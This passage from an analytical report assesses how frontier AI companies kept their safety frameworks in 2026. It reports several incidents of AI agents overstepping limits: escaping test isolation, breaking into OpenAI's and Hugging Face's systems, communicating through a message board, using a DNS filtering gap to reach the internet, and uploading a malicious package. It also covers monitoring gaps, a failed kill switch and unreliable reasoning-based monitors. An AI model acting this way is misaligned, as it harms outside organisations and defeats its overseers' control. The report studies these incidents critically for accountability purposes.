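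In both cases METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to reflect the changes METR had seen. Outside review therefore seems to improve the published reasoning, but these reviews provide little evidence that it changed any safeguards. Anthropic also chose which argument to make, and METR judged whether the evidence supported it, so both could miss a danger that Anthropic had not thought to discuss.

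METR instead built its own case in its February and March 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which reposts METR's summary, adds that METR could read the models' written reasoning and surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR published, but had no editorial control.

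METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. It expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, reports that monitoring had predictable gaps, but that METR saw no long-term goal of gaining power in any company's models during training or normal use.

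According to the same summary, a company could leave the pilot without any public notice. This matters for comparison because the company with the most to hide would have the best reason to leave. The pilot also focused on agents that might cause harm inside a company, so it can't show whether the four companies followed the rest of their frameworks. Still, METR published its warning in May, and OpenAI's agents demonstrated the problem in July.

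### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its agents' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show everything the agents could do. The agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The company says nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

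Frameworks rely on tests that bring out a model's full abilities, and it is normal to reduce the model's safeguards for these tests. In July the agents did the damage during the test, before OpenAI had reached the conclusion that would have triggered its strictest safeguards.

Staff had also missed a warning. According to OpenAI's later technical report, one of its teams saw agents communicating through a message board in late May but didn't stop the work or tell senior people. A rule about capability thresholds doesn't cover what an engineer should do in that situation.

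### Did the frameworks require the pauses?

OpenAI responded to the incidents of 2026 by stopping work three times, each time with a different scope.

| When | What prompted it | What OpenAI stopped | Did its framework call for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The break-in | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Not through a capability threshold |
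| August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Partly |
| 25 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not through a capability threshold |

The August case comes closest to what OpenAI had written. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra and other hacking-related work now needed the strictest security, and that many Astra runs stayed paused until they met it. Other Astra runs continued. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on two questions an outsider can't settle: how far OpenAI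 had worked out its safeguards, and whether a model that only "may" be Critical counts.

OpenAI also announced that it would go beyond the framework. Before July it had monitored its internal coding agents and its riskiest training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system relies partly on what models write as they reason, and Fortune (2026) points out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this writing doesn't reliably reveal the models' motives.

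A real incident tested the new monitoring in September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. Stopping the model apparently went less well. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the "kill switch failed".

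The August procedure required staff to stop the suspicious activity. OpenAI went much further and stopped training and evaluation of all its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. It resumed on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. Three weeks later, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

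These pauses are evidence that a company's published text doesn't always predict its conduct. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had listed OpenAI among the companies that had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. Within weeks OpenAI paused on its own, and it did so again in September. But the pauses were short, ChatGPT stayed available, and both pauses followed public embarrassments. They are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for six months over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, which is the purpose of a pause commitment.

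In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules that the company had mostly already adopted after its own failures. Frontier training runs no longer have live internet access, and a central system can cut off a run's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### How rivals responded

OpenAI's rivals had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 hacking evaluations and disclosed three escapes, according to 北京商报. Its models reached real servers, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. eWeek reports that Meta also disclosed models reaching real organisations during tests.

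Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to its 186-page risk report and argued it had no need to pause while its safeguards held. This is consistent with its current framework, which calls for an argument about risk where the 2023 version called for a pause. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training and froze the configuration of some training environments after its own escapes.

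The companies quickly came to share a vocabulary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that all the frontier companies had settled on the mild word "pacing" and had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. At that point only OpenAI had announced a pause in training its main models. A company can sign a letter in a day, and this one committed none of them to a particular delay, so the case fits well with the sociologists' expectation that words spread faster than practices.

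### What remains invisible

Outsiders learn little about how companies internally use models they have not yet released or never will. In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that staff had tried out a model designed for long tasks and seen kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI removed their access while it worked on the problem. This was sensible, but the public knows about it only because OpenAI chose to publish it. The framework OpenAI wrote for new laws covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

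Anthropic's risk reports cover internal use more systematically, but with a delay. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report described the situation on 15 July, and that a month is now a long time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of that report but had not used it, although METR did review one section. Someone comparing frameworks would give Anthropic credit for the Trust's power to request a review but would miss METR's review.

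Outsiders know even less about staffing. The most specific figure is 北京商报's report that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its escapes. That sounds like a serious effort, though nobody outside the company knows how many people already did this work or how long the engineers will stay. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and that point was based on what the companies had written. Companies could easily publish a yearly count of safety staff and the share of computing power those staff receive, and these figures would be fairly hard to fake for long.

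Decisions not to release a model are probably the hardest to see. Anthropic's August report mentions a model the company had not released, whose purpose is unclear. According to thezvi, it might be a specialised internal tool, or it might be too capable or dangerous to release. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that gives up a year's revenue to keep a dangerous model private from one that found the model too expensive to run or wanted to keep it for itself. The first company can't get credit in any of the indexes unless it explains its decision and lets someone check the explanation.
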